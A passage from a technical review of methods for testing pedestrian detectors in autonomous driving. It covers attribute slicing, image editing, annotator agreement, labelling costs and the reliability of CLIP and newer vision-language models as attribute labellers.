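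The matching also helps locate the difficult cases. Pedestrians with body 4 who are the closest match for someone with body 9 have an average IoU of 0.41, while the other pedestrians with body 4 average 0.60. Results for body 4 are therefore also poor when its five values resemble those of body 9. Similarly, the researchers used body 8 to split the pedestrians with body 9 into groups averaging 0.51 and 0.39. A developer could search the lower-scoring group for a common cause, which the researchers leave for later work.

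### What the matching can miss

Body 9's real size could also explain its result, because two of the five properties, the number of pixels and the area of the box, depend on how big the person is. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila identify the bodies only by number. If body 9 is one of the six children, the method would have paired it with adults who were farther away or less visible, and its disadvantage would have disappeared for the same reason as in the example of equal pixel height. CARLA placed the pedestrians at random, so there is no obvious reason for body 9 to have stood in more difficult places than the others. A small body would explain the pattern well, but the published results don't settle the question.

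The researchers recognise the underlying distinction in their introduction, where they imagine a classifier that does badly on one breed of dog, either because the breed is small or because most of its photos came from a different camera. Size is part of the breed, unlike the camera, but matching on both would remove the gap in either case. To measure the risk to people with body 9, a tester could match only on distance, occlusion and position, leaving out pixel count and box area.

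The analysis also excludes every pedestrian with an IoU of zero, which removes the complete misses, the most important cases for a safety test. Suppose the network detects one body every time with an IoU of 0.5, and another only half the time but with an IoU of 0.6. The second body would look better, although the network misses half the pedestrians who have it.

The five properties don't include clothing, the direction a person faces or their contrast with the background. Matched pedestrians can differ in all of these, so the gap for body 23 could come from clothes that don't stand out well. It could also come from the low number of training examples rather than the body's appearance. Because the researchers used training images, the results measure how well the network learned these bodies, which may differ from how well it recognises them in new scenes.

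### Painting pedestrians into photographs

Image-generating software can change a pedestrian's coat in an existing traffic photograph, which is useful because the same moment can't be photographed again. *Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios* (Gannamaneni, Klein and colleagues, 2024) used such software to paint new pedestrians into Cityscapes photographs.

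Their program looks for a free area of road or pavement and marks a rectangle there. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, then fills the rectangle with a person. The text specifies the person's age, gender, skin colour and shirt colour, and whether they are walking or running, which gives 112 combinations. A stick figure sets the pose. Each image takes about eight seconds.

The person in the image doesn't always match the text. When the team asked for a red shirt, the model sometimes produced red shoes or trousers instead. The program therefore uses CLIP to label each image and keeps only those whose five labels all match the request. The team calls this a self-consistency check because CLIP's text component also guides the image generation. If CLIP and the generator misrepresent an attribute in the same way, the check won't detect the error.

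The program produced 1,439 images and kept the 649 that passed its CLIP check. The team inspected a tenth of each set by eye and found that 69.2% of images matched the request before the check and 87.5% after it. The check also rejected about 40% of the correct images, which matters less when new ones are easy to generate. But it rejects some attributes far more often than others. CLIP labelled only 5% of the requested brown shirts as brown, so the final set contains hardly any brown shirts.

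These images can add rare kinds of pedestrian to a test set, but they don't isolate an attribute. Two images with different shirt colours also show different people in different streets. The team also notes that the colours in the painted area look unnaturally saturated for some shirts, such as red and green ones. This saturation would be a confounder, since a detector might respond to it rather than to the colour of the shirt.

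The team tried three segmentation networks on the images. The strongest marked the painted pedestrians without problems, but a weaker version of the same design and an older network made visible errors, even though the pedestrians were in full view in front of the car. The team judged these results by eye because it had no exact outlines for the painted pedestrians, so there is no IoU or miss rate for any attribute.

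### Editing one feature at a time

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that comes closer to changing a single attribute. It starts with a rule, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car will not accelerate", and 100 images for which the output of the network under test satisfies the rule. An image-editing model then makes ten versions of each image, changing one feature that should make no difference, such as the colour of the vehicle in front. If the output for an edited version violates the rule, the edit has changed the network's behaviour.

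A second model that handles both images and text then compares the failed versions with the originals and lists the differences. The software groups similar descriptions and uses the most common ones to choose narrower edits for the next round. It went from changing the whole vehicle to changing only its colour or type, and then to particular colours, including teal, which was not on the researchers' original list.

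For the rule about the vehicle in front, the network failed in 39.7% of the images with a green vehicle, 11.3% with a blue one and 10.5% with a truck. With a green truck, it failed in 25.5%. The effect of green therefore seems to depend on the type of vehicle, or on other changes the edit introduced.

The evidence has limited relevance to pedestrians. The driving data came from CARLA rather than real streets, and the network tested predicted steering and acceleration. The edits changed vehicles or backgrounds, never the appearance of a pedestrian. The closest case is a small rover built at NASA, whose detector had to recognise a pedestrian in its path while the background changed.

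### Whether an edit changes only the intended attribute

Mozumder and colleagues checked their edited images with automatic classifiers and found that the condition in the rule, such as a vehicle close in front, still held in 93.4% of them on average. An edit that turned the vehicle green and also changed its shape or shadow would have passed, so the check doesn't show that everything else stayed the same. The classifiers also make mistakes. Only 71.4% of images passed in the lowest-scoring group, where the edits changed the density of trees, but the researchers looked at examples and concluded that the condition still held.

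Other work on edited images has tested for side effects more directly. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses software to outline the region that should change, then requires enough change in colour and structure inside the outline and very little outside. *CounterFace* (2024), a set of edited portraits, keeps an image only if automatic checks find no visible artefacts and confirm that it has the right attributes. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024), people compared original and repainted photographs to see whether clothing colours and nearby objects still matched, and rated skin tone in both versions.

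If an edit darkens a pedestrian's coat, an outline check would catch a change to the street behind the person but would miss the coat also becoming longer or bulkier. A change in shape can also lower the IoU, even when the detector finds the edited person perfectly, if the tester still scores against the original box or outline.

A change in contrast needs different treatment because contrast is a mediator between clothing and detection. Darkening a coat in front of a dark wall makes the pedestrian stand out less, as dark clothing does in real traffic, so a tester who rejected such edits would remove the effect they wanted to measure.

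Editing may also leave traces that affect a detector regardless of the new colour. One way to estimate their effect is to have the software repaint the coat in its original colour. Suppose a detector misses 6% of pedestrians in the original photographs, 9% after this neutral edit and 15% after the coat turns dark. If the traces have the same effect in both edits, they account for 3 of the 9 additional percentage points, and the dark coat for the other 6. The neutral edit is especially useful for a method like SeFaR, which starts only with images the network handled correctly. The network will have only narrowly succeeded on some of these, so almost any change could cause a few failures.

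## Attributes labelled by people: agreement and cost

Photographs of real traffic come with no record of a pedestrian's age or clothing, so people have to judge these from the image. Three labelling projects show how reliable such judgements are. Two labelled attributes such as age and activity, and the third labelled whether the object in a box was a person.

### Three labelling projects

*Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest labelling project, which covers about 90,000 people in six datasets, including CityPersons and EuroCity Persons. The labels record age, sex, skin tone, means of transport, and whether the person is part of a group.

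Following short instructions, annotators marked someone as a child only if the person was clearly recognisable as one, up to about 12 years old and visibly smaller than an adult. They judged sex by traditional male or female appearance. For skin tone, they looked for exposed skin, such as a hand or neck, and chose the closer of two coloured buttons, light or dark. The team didn't ask them to label elderly people separately because elderly people are hard to tell from younger adults at this resolution.

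Five annotators first labelled 15 images from each dataset together on a projected screen. They wrote their answers on paper, compared them, and used the discussion to refine the guidelines. All five then labelled a shared set of at least 5,400 people. Only one annotator labelled each of the remaining people, about 94% of the total, so nobody checked those labels independently.

Annotators could answer "unknown" for everything except group, either when they couldn't see enough or when they felt they were relying on a stereotype. In the second case they could also answer according to the stereotype, so two people could follow the instructions correctly and still disagree.

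*CAR* (Metwaly, Kim and colleagues, 2021) adds attributes to Cityscapes, the source of the CityPersons images. Its ten pedestrian attributes include the visible share of the body (in steps of 20%), whether the person is an adult or a child, their activity, and whether they are carrying or pushing something. They do not include sex, skin tone or clothing colour. Five annotators judged each person and could answer "Unclear". The labelling software mixed in test items with known answers and gave each annotator a quality score. Each answer was weighted by its annotator's score, so two reliable annotators could outvote three unreliable ones.

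Metwaly and colleagues labelled 2,445 of the 20,739 people, riders and groups of people in the Cityscapes annotations. They don't report how often the annotators agreed or how many answers were "Unclear".

The third project, *Garbage in, Garbage out* (Scholz, 2024), is a bachelor's thesis written at Quality Match, a company in Heidelberg that checks annotations. It used 6,000 images from EuroCity Persons. For each box, annotators answered yes/no questions, such as whether the object was a human being, a reflection, a mannequin or a person on a poster. Each question went to five annotators, and to as many as five more if the first five disagreed. Annotators could also answer "can't solve".

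### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be misleading for a rare attribute. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 pedestrians and each marks five as children, but no pedestrian is marked as a child by both. Their raw agreement is 90%, because they both label the other 90 people as adults, even though they disagree about everyone whom either of them marked as a child.

A chance-corrected measure compares this with the agreement that would occur if both annotators handed out their labels at random. Each calls 5% of people children and 95% adults, so the expected agreement is

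$$P_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$$

With an actual agreement $P$ of 0.90, the corrected value, called kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = -0.05$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these annotators do slightly worse than chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators. For each pedestrian, $P$ is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer. If four out of five annotators say "adult" and one says "child", six of the ten pairs agree, so $P$ is 0.6. The tester averages $P$ over all pedestrians and calculates $P_e$ from the overall share of each label. The table shows Fernández Llorca and colleagues' results for their shared set, along with the percentage of "unknown" labels in the full data.

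| Attribute | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | "Unknown", lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 94.6% | 0.91 | no such option |
| Means of transport | 95.0% | 0.84 | 2–6% |
| Sex | 76.3% | 0.62 | 8–22% |
| Skin tone | 73.5% | 0.49 | 7–48% |
| Age | 94.7% | 0.42 | 1–6% |

Age has almost the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa, because over 90% of the people in every dataset are adults and chance would produce 90.9% agreement. Kappa tends to be low whenever one label dominates, so a low value doesn't prove that the annotators were careless. The counts are more informative than kappa here. All five annotators chose either "adult" or "child" for 5,352 people, and they disagreed on only 50. But children make up only about 1% of people in these datasets, so a set of this size would contain roughly 50 children, about the same as the number of disputed cases.

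When the annotators disagreed about a person's sex, they mostly disagreed about whether they could tell. All five gave the same answer for 60% of the people in the shared set, and for 95% of those for whom nobody answered "unknown". In one photograph, a person with a male build stands with their back to the camera, carrying a bag. Three annotators thought this was enough to decide, and two did not.

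When four annotators agree and one doesn't, the cause is often a simple mistake. In one image, an annotator seems to have swapped the labels of a cyclist and a pedestrian. The error is noticeable because four other people labelled the same image, but it would have gone unnoticed in the part of the data that only one person labelled.

### When annotators can't tell whether it is a person

Some disagreements can't be settled from the image. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024), the paper that followed from the thesis, distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from error. For example, a few dark pixels behind a parked car may or may not be a person. The definition of the class can also cause ambiguity. A common rule counts someone with a bicycle as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground, but the feet are often out of view. Adding more rules helps only up to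 a point, because annotators start to forget them.

Scholz measured ambiguity from the answers to the question of whether the object is a human being. With $n$ answers in total, of which $n_{\text{yes}}$ are "yes" and $n_?$ are "can't solve", the ambiguity is

$$\alpha = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n_?}{n}\right)\cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n - n_?} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

If all annotators answer "yes", or all answer "no", the ambiguity is 0. Six "yes" answers, two "no" and two "can't solve" give 0.6. An even split between "yes" and "no" gives 1, and a box that nobody could solve also has an ambiguity of 1 by definition.

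Asking several people about every box in EuroCity Persons would have cost too much, so Scholz used a model trained on the answers for the 6,000 images to predict the rest. According to these predictions, 8.6% of the pedestrians in the training data and 7.3% in the validation data have an ambiguity of at least 0.65. Many of them are behind parked cars with only their heads showing. In the most ambiguous group, almost 90% have an occlusion tag.

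To measure the effect on a detector, Scholz trained one version of Cascade R-CNN on all the training data and another without the ambiguous 8.6%. He tested both on the full validation set:

| Training data | False alarms | Missed pedestrians | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2,929 | 3,001 | 14.1% |
| Without ambiguous pedestrians | 1,982 | 3,652 | 17.1% |

Leaving out the ambiguous pedestrians removed a third of the false alarms but added 651 misses. The log-average miss rate compares detectors at equal numbers of false alarms, so it still improved slightly on every subset except the occluded one. Schwirten and colleagues recommend removing highly ambiguous examples from the training data, which also saves training time, but they warn that this removes a disproportionate number of occluded people. For emergency braking, the extra misses could matter more than the better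 score, though a lower confidence threshold might recover some of the missed pedestrians. Scholz trained each version only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The test labels had errors too. Annotators checked the false alarms and found that about 100 for each detector were real people without a box in EuroCity Persons. Of the "missed pedestrians", 193 were so ambiguous that Scholz thought a detector shouldn't lose points for missing them. In the most extreme case, he calculates, such boxes could move an entry eight places on the benchmark's leaderboard.

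The occlusion levels used to assign pedestrians to the "reasonable" and "occluded" subsets were also unreliable. Annotators disagreed with 25.2% of the levels recorded for missed pedestrians, usually by one level. These were difficult cases, so the disagreement rate for all pedestrians is probably lower. The question also didn't distinguish pedestrians hidden by an object from those cut off by the image border. Correcting the levels changed the log-average miss rates only slightly.

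### Which pedestrians get a label

Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled only people whose box covers at least 6,000 pixels, because annotators couldn't recognise sex or skin tone reliably in smaller ones. Only 107,856 of the 507,049 people in the six datasets, or 21%, are that large. (The paper equates the limit with a box of 173 by 346 pixels, but such a box would cover almost 60,000.)

A box with CityPersons proportions and an area of 6,000 pixels is 121 pixels tall. In the Cityscapes camera, a 1.7 m adult is that tall at about 32 m and a 1.0 m child at about 19 m. Between these distances, the adult gets labels but the child doesn't, so the size limit may explain part of the low share of children. The limit also excludes adults at 44 m, the distance needed for emergency braking from 50 km/h on a slippery road.

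The people above the limit are also easier to detect, as the CityPersons results by pixel height show. A test that uses these labels would not reveal a weakness that affects only small figures, such as dark coats merging with the background at a distance.

The "unknown" answers exclude more people, and not at random. In the Tsinghua-Daimler dataset, which mainly shows cyclists in Beijing, annotators couldn't determine the skin tone of 48% of people, probably because the riders wore thick winter clothes. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also give skin tone at night as an example of when annotators may have to answer "unknown". A comparison by skin tone would then leave out many of the night scenes where differences in contrast might matter most.

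Even a moderate number of unknowns can hide a large gap. Suppose a detector misses 5% of 400 people labelled male and 5% of 400 labelled female, but 20% of another 200 whose sex is unknown. The labelled data show no difference. If the 40 missed people in the unknown group were all women and the 160 others all men, the miss rates would be

$$\text{women: } \frac{20+40}{400+40} = 13.6\%, \qquad \text{men: } \frac{20}{400+160} = 3.6\%$$

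The reverse is equally possible. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the labels alone can't rule it out. Fernández Llorca and colleagues are unsure who the unknowns are. At one point they suggest that a dataset with fewer unknowns would show a larger majority of men, but at another they suggest that annotators may choose "unclear" more often for people who look closer to female, which points the other way.

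Keeping only the people on whom annotators agree has a similar effect. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, an earlier study of skin tone on the American BDD100K dataset filtered its crowdsourced labels this way, after setting a minimum box size.

A tester can at least report the miss rate of the unknown group separately. If it is much higher than the rate for labelled people, comparisons among labelled people are weak evidence about the unknown group. With video, a tester can also label each person when they are close to the car and copy the label to earlier frames in which they appear small. The Joint Research Centre's annotation tool already copies attributes between frames of a sequence in one dataset, nuImages. Copying works for age or clothing, which stay the same between frames, but not for occlusion or pose.

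### Time and price

None of the three projects reports how long a label took or what it cost. Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) describe the method Scholz used to predict annotators' answers in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*. They say it can save a "high double-digit percentage" of the cost, but they give no price per label either.

A rough estimate is still possible. The working time is

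$$T = N \cdot A \cdot R \cdot t$$

where $N$ is the number of pedestrians, $A$ the number of attributes, $R$ the number of annotators per pedestrian and $t$ the time for one judgement. The table assumes 90,000 pedestrians with five attributes each, and a labour cost of €20 an hour. The times and the hourly cost are assumptions, not figures from the projects.

| Annotators per pedestrian | 4 seconds per judgement | 10 seconds per judgement |
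|---|---|---|
| Five for 5,400 people, one for the rest | 620 hours, €12,400 | 1,550 hours, €31,000 |
| Five for everyone | 2,500 hours, €50,000 | 6,250 hours, €125,000 |

This excludes drawing the boxes, building the annotation tool and training the annotators. Having five annotators judge each person would cost about four times as much as the mixed design, which helps explain why most of the 90,000 people had only one annotator.

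Rare attributes are expensive to label. If 1% of pedestrians are children, finding 500 children means labelling 50,000 people. If five annotators each spend 4 seconds judging each person's age, this takes about 278 hours, or €11 per child. It is cheaper to have one annotator look at everyone and four more check only the people marked "child" or "unknown". If these are 4% of the total, the work falls to about 65 hours, or less than €3 per child. But this method misses any child the first annotator marks as an adult.

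For comparison, describing each of the 89 3D people in the KI Absicherung data once would take about two and a half hours of work in total, if five annotators each judged five attributes at 4 seconds per judgement.

### Judgements about appearance

The labels for sex, age and skin tone record how a person looks to an annotator. Fernández Llorca and colleagues acknowledge that gender isn't binary and that appearance may not match identity, but they told annotators to choose between male and female appearance. They also mention ethical and privacy concerns about labelling such attributes, but don't discuss any particular law.

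Appearance is arguably the right thing to record when testing a detector, since it is all a camera captures. But differences in miss rate between labelled groups are hard to interpret. Annotators judge sex partly by hair and clothes, so a higher miss rate for people labelled female could be due to long coats or skirts. Annotators label people as children only if they are small, so the label "child" doesn't separate age from size. They judge skin tone by comparing skin with a coloured button on a screen, and shade or poor exposure could make the same person look darker. The skin tone label may therefore partly reflect the lighting, which can itself affect detection.

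Some attributes cannot be reliably labelled from an image. Metwaly and colleagues ask annotators whether a pedestrian is blind or has another disability. An annotator may see a white cane or a wheelchair, but many disabilities are not visible, so "not disabled" means only that the annotator saw no sign of one. Their attribute for impaired hearing avoids this problem because, despite its name, it refers to headphones and other things that block sound.

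Annotators have to guess in unclear cases if the list of values has no "unknown". *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) describes a behaviour dataset with the labels child, young, adult and senior, each combined with male or female, and no value for unclear cases. Its annotators worked with video clips of 5 to 15 seconds, which show more than a single image, but a user of the labels can't tell a confident "senior" from a guess. The Joint Research Centre's team, by contrast, considered "senior" too difficult to label.

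## Attributes labelled by CLIP and later vision-language models

Because labelling by hand is expensive, researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS have tried to get the labels from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Without special training in pedestrian attributes, CLIP labels an image by comparing it with short descriptions, a method called zero-shot classification.

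### How CLIP labels a pedestrian

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. During training, the vectors of an image and its own caption became more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. To label a pedestrian's age, a tester goes through these steps:

1. Cut the pedestrian out of the street image, using the annotated box.
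2. Make the crop square, because CLIP works on square images and its standard processing could distort a tall, narrow figure. A box of 82 by 200 pixels needs 59 pixels of padding on each side.
3. Run the crop through the image network to get a vector $v$.
4. Write a sentence for each candidate attribute, such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person", and run each through the text network to get a vector $t_k$.
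5. Calculate how similar $v$ is to each $t_k$, and choose the attribute with the highest value.

The measure is the cosine similarity $s_k$, and a softmax function turns the similarities into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1:

$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\|v\|\,\|t_k\|}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\tau s_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

The scale factor $\tau$ is about 100 in the released models, so a small difference in similarity makes a large difference in the shares. Similarities of 0.26 for "young" and 0.25 for "old" give shares of 73% and 27%. These shares only compare the sentences on the list, so 73% is not the probability that the person is young, and one of the attributes gets the largest share even if none of them fits.

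Processing the images takes most of the computation, but each pedestrian's image has to go through the image network only once. After that, testing another attribute means processing a few more sentences.

### How the sentences change the answer

*Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of writing the descriptions given to CLIP for autonomous driving (AD) datasets. The simple version used one sentence per attribute. The other used a group of sentences that combined words such as "young" and "younger" with "person", "man", "woman", "guy" and "lady".

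The original CLIP method averages the text vectors of the sentences for each label before comparing them with the image. The 2023 team applied the softmax to the individual sentences first and then averaged, which gives more weight to sentences that fit the image closely. Suppose two "young" sentences have similarities of 0.27 and 0.21, and two "old" sentences both have 0.25. Averaging first favours "old", by roughly 0.25 to 0.24. Applying the softmax first gives "young" a probability of 79%, because the sentence at 0.27 gets the most weight.

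The wording made a large difference for pedestrians rendered in the CARLA simulator. With single sentences, CLIP labelled 94% of the adults as children, and only 27% of all age labels were correct. The groups of sentences raised the share of correct labels to 59%. But 77% of the pedestrians were adults, so labelling everyone as an adult would have been more accurate.

More sentences can also make the labels less accurate. For pale skin in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy fell from 84% to 56% when the team added descriptions such as "sickly". CLIP then found 81% of the people recorded as pale, up from 41%, but it also labelled nearly half of the others as pale. Better wording might not have solved the problem, because a simple linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors, using the correct labels instead of sentences, couldn't separate the two groups cleanly either.

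CLIP's labels depend on the list of alternatives as much as on the wording. The list of shirt colours for CARLA did not include black, but the list for real street images did. In the Cityscapes sample, 18 of the 60 people wore black shirts, and CLIP would have given all 18 another colour with the CARLA list. The alternatives can also change what a label means. A 30-year-old may count as "young" if the other choice is "old", but not if it is "adult".

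### From celebrity portraits to pedestrians

The 2023 team tested CLIP on attributes such as age, sex, glasses, beards and hats. The table shows the accuracy for the attributes they also tested on pedestrians, using the groups of sentences. RailSem19 is a set of images taken from trains and trams.

| Attribute | CelebA (202,599 portraits) | CARLA (19,090 crops) | Cityscapes (60 crops) | RailSem19 (63 crops) |
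|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99% | 71% | 92% | 89% |
| Age | 86% | 59% | 65% | 68% |
| Skin colour | 56% | 73% | not tested | not tested |
| Shirt colour | not tested | 45% | 78% | 66% |
| Trouser colour | not tested | 17% | 48% | 50% |

CLIP's accuracy was lower on Cityscapes than on CelebA, by 7 percentage points for sex and 21 for age. All 21 age errors in Cityscapes were young people whom CLIP labelled as old. Only the CelebA portraits provide evidence about small accessories, and accuracy is misleading there because most people wore none. CLIP was right about hats in 96% of portraits, but always answering "no hat" would have been right in 95%. Only 56% of the people CLIP labelled as wearing a hat had one.

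Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues attribute the weaker results on pedestrians mainly to the images. CelebA shows large, clear faces, while a street crop usually shows the whole body, sometimes in an unusual pose, in poor light or partly hidden. Shade also changes how a colour looks, and occlusion leaves fewer pixels showing it. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that CLIP is better at attributes people often mention in captions.

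CLIP's labels for trouser colour closely followed its labels for shirt colour, with a correlation of 0.90 in CARLA and 0.71 in Cityscapes. In Cityscapes, CLIP identified only 3 of the 13 pairs of blue trousers. The team believes that CLIP mostly responds to the dominant colour in the crop, whichever garment the sentence mentions. A tester using these labels might attribute a detector's weakness to trouser colour when shirt colour was the cause.

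The Cityscapes results come from an easy sample, because the team kept only crops of single pedestrians whose boxes covered at least 25,000 pixels. With CityPersons proportions, such a box is at least 247 pixels tall, so a 1.7 m adult must be within about 16 m of the camera. For CARLA, the minimum was 1,000 pixels. This difference in minimum size may explain part of the difference in results between the two datasets, along with the domain gap between rendered and real images that the team mentions.

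The scoring was also more lenient on real images. CARLA records the colour of each shirt, but for Cityscapes and RailSem19, two people judged whether CLIP's answers were plausible. Someone who sees the answer "brown" may accept it for a dark grey coat in bad light. Asking the two people to label the images before seeing CLIP's answers would have been a stricter test.

### What sixty checked labels show

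In their 2025 paper, Gannamaneni and colleagues used a larger version of CLIP to label the pedestrians in BDD100K, Cityscapes and RailSem19. They first removed small pedestrians, partly because neither people nor CLIP can label them reliably, and partly because size affects detection so strongly that it could have dominated the search for weaknesses. People then checked 60 crops for each attribute in each dataset, except for attributes such as occlusion that came from other sources.

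Each cell gives the precision and then the recall of CLIP's labels, not of a detector. The precision of "young" is the share of people labelled young who are young, so a slice with low precision contains many people who are labelled wrongly. Recall is the share of young people whom CLIP labels as young, so a slice with low recall leaves out many people who belong in it.

| Label | BDD100K | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
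|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 84% / 90% | 97% / 95% | 85% / 87% |
| Male | 94% / 88% | 97% / 97% | 94% / 92% |
| Young | 69% / 93% | 56% / 97% | 42% / 94% |
| Adult | 95% / 76% | 99% / 70% | 97% / 55% |
| Bright clothing | 81% / 30% | 85% / 23% | 79% / 66% |
| Dark clothing | 76% / 96% | 65% / 97% | 82% / 89% |
| Dark skin | 82% / 92% | 55% / 71% | 56% / 76% |
| White skin | 99% / 96% | 95% / 91% | 89% / 75% |
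| Blurry | 71% / 42% | 63% / 87% | 87% / 64% |
| Not blurry | 48% / 74% | 95% / 82% | 84% / 95% |
| Construction worker | not tested | not tested | 65% / 55% |

The labels for sex are the most reliable, with a precision of 84 to 97%. The precision for "young" is only 42 to 69%, and in RailSem19 most of the people labelled young were adults. Some labels are nearly useless, such as "not blurry" in BDD100K, which was wrong about half the time.

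The recall for bright clothing in Cityscapes is low because CLIP rarely chose that label. To estimate recall, the researchers combined the precision of both labels with the number of pedestrians who received each:

$$r = \frac{P\,q_P}{P\,q_P + N\,(1 - q_N)}$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of people CLIP labelled "bright" and "dark", and $q_P$ and $q_N$ are the shares of each group labelled correctly. The published values imply that CLIP labelled about 11 of every 100 pedestrians as bright, about 9 of them correctly. Of the 89 it labelled as dark, about 31 (35%) wore bright clothes. CLIP therefore correctly labelled about 9 of the roughly 40 brightly dressed people, or 23%.

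The same calculation suggests that the label "young" covers more than children. CLIP labelled almost half of the Cityscapes pedestrians as young, and the checkers accepted 56% of these labels, so more than a quarter of pedestrians were accepted as young. Annotators in Fernández Llorca and colleagues' study marked only about 1% of people as children. The checkers must therefore have accepted many teenagers or young adults, and a high miss rate for "young" people would be weak evidence of how often detectors miss children.

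Sixty samples leave considerable uncertainty. If $l$ of $n$ checked labels are correct and all values of the true precision $q$ were equally likely beforehand, then

$$p(q \mid l, n) \propto q^l (1-q)^{n-l}$$

When 34 of 60 labels are correct, the estimated accuracy is 56%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the true value lies between about 44 and 69% with 95% probability. The difference in accuracy for "young" between BDD100K and Cityscapes could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between BDD100K and RailSem19 probably isn't. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many checks.

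Recall can be far less certain, especially for rare attributes. CLIP labelled only about 5% of the RailSem19 pedestrians as construction workers, so a few more workers among the other 95% would change the result a lot. The paper gives a recall of 55% plus or minus 6 points, but its recall column simply repeats the uncertainty of the precision. On the published figures, the 95% range for construction workers is roughly 30 to 90%. (The caption also calls the printed uncertainties half a standard deviation, although the formula gives about the same values for a full one.)

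Checking 60 crops this way for each of the ten Cityscapes attributes requires 600 judgements, which take 40 minutes at 4 seconds each. A tester could therefore check several hundred crops per attribute, and could ask more than one person to do so.

### Newer models

Newer vision-language models can answer written questions about an image and follow detailed instructions, so a tester can define "child" in the prompt instead of relying on the word alone. Direct tests of how well these models label the age, sex or clothing of pedestrians in driving images are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

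In the closest test in driving, *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo to recognise 232 features of driving scenes, such as road markings and types of precipitation. They excluded pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors already find them. They compared prompting methods on GPT-4o and got the best results by splitting the list among several "experts", each with its own instructions, definitions and reasoning steps. For example, the weather instructions first ask whether anything is falling, then what it is and how heavily. Similar instructions might help with "young" if they gave an age limit and the signs to look for. But the images were mostly daytime scenes chosen to show each feature clearly, and each had only one label, so the test measures recall but not false labels.

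In *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models*, Shukla and Sonalkar (2026) tested newer models on fashion products. The models reached an F1 score of 64.0%, averaged so that rare labels count as much as common ones. A simple classifier trained on the image vectors of Fashion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for clothing, reached 21%. Cheaper models performed over 90% as well as the most expensive ones, so a tester may not need the largest model.

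The newer models were much worse at recognising when an attribute did not apply, with an F1 score of 34.1%. This matters for occluded pedestrians. If a parked car hides someone's legs, the correct label for trouser colour is "unknown", and a model that guesses a colour adds an error that looks like any other label. If a dataset has boxes for the visible part of the body, as CityPersons does, the tester can avoid such errors by not asking about trousers when the legs are hidden.

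The strongest results on pedestrians come from a model trained on human labels. *VLM-PAR* (Sellam, Bekhouche and colleagues, 2025) uses SigLIP 2, a newer model similar to CLIP, and trains small additional networks to predict attributes from its output. On PA-100K, a set of 100,000 surveillance images, its mean accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 89.8% for an earlier method based on CLIP. Mean accuracy gives equal weight to people with and without an attribute, so always choosing the more common answer scores only 50%. On another dataset, Market-1501, mean accuracy also rose, but the F1 score fell from 88.8% to 79.2% because the model assigned more attributes to people who didn't have them.

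This approach extends human labelling but still depends on it, because the model learns from labelled people (80,000 in PA-100K). Surveillance cameras also show people from different angles than a car's camera does. A tester could train such a model on the people Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled in driving images, but would still need to check it on separate pedestrians.

Vision-language models still have difficulty classifying pedestrians' gestures. Bossen et al. (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, report F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.39 for traffic gestures, compared with 0.70 for an expert baseline. Reliable gesture labels would be useful because unusual gestures may explain some of the misses in Hagn's tests.

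Gannamaneni and colleagues distinguish labelling errors caused by image problems, such as low resolution or heavy occlusion, from those caused by the labelling model. A newer model can reduce only the second kind, because it can't recover details that the image doesn't contain.

### When labels and detections fail together

Wrong labels are easiest to deal with when they are unrelated to the detector's misses, because they then mainly mix the slices and make the differences between them look smaller. But poor light, blur and occlusion can cause both wrong labels and misses, which makes the effect on the results harder to predict.

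The next table uses the shares estimated for clothing in Cityscapes and invented miss rates. It assumes that CLIP mislabels bright clothes as dark mostly when the person is in shade, where the detector also misses more people.

| Actual clothing | CLIP's label | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 9% | 4% |
| bright | dark | 31% | 10% |
| dark | dark | 58% | 5% |
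| dark | bright | 2% | 5% |

The detector misses 8.7% of people in bright clothes and 5% of those in dark clothes. A tester who relied on CLIP's labels would find miss rates of 4.2% for "bright" and 6.7% for "dark", and would conclude that dark clothing was the weakness. The problem is shade, so collecting more training images of dark coats would not solve it.

Gannamaneni and colleagues report some dependence between labelling errors and detector errors in their experiments, though not for every attribute. Measuring this dependence takes a lot of human work, so their practical correction for wrong labels assumes that the errors are independent. The audit is too small to test this assumption. Of 60 Cityscapes crops labelled "dark", about 21 would be mislabelled, and even with a miss rate of 10% the detector would have missed only about two of those 21 people.

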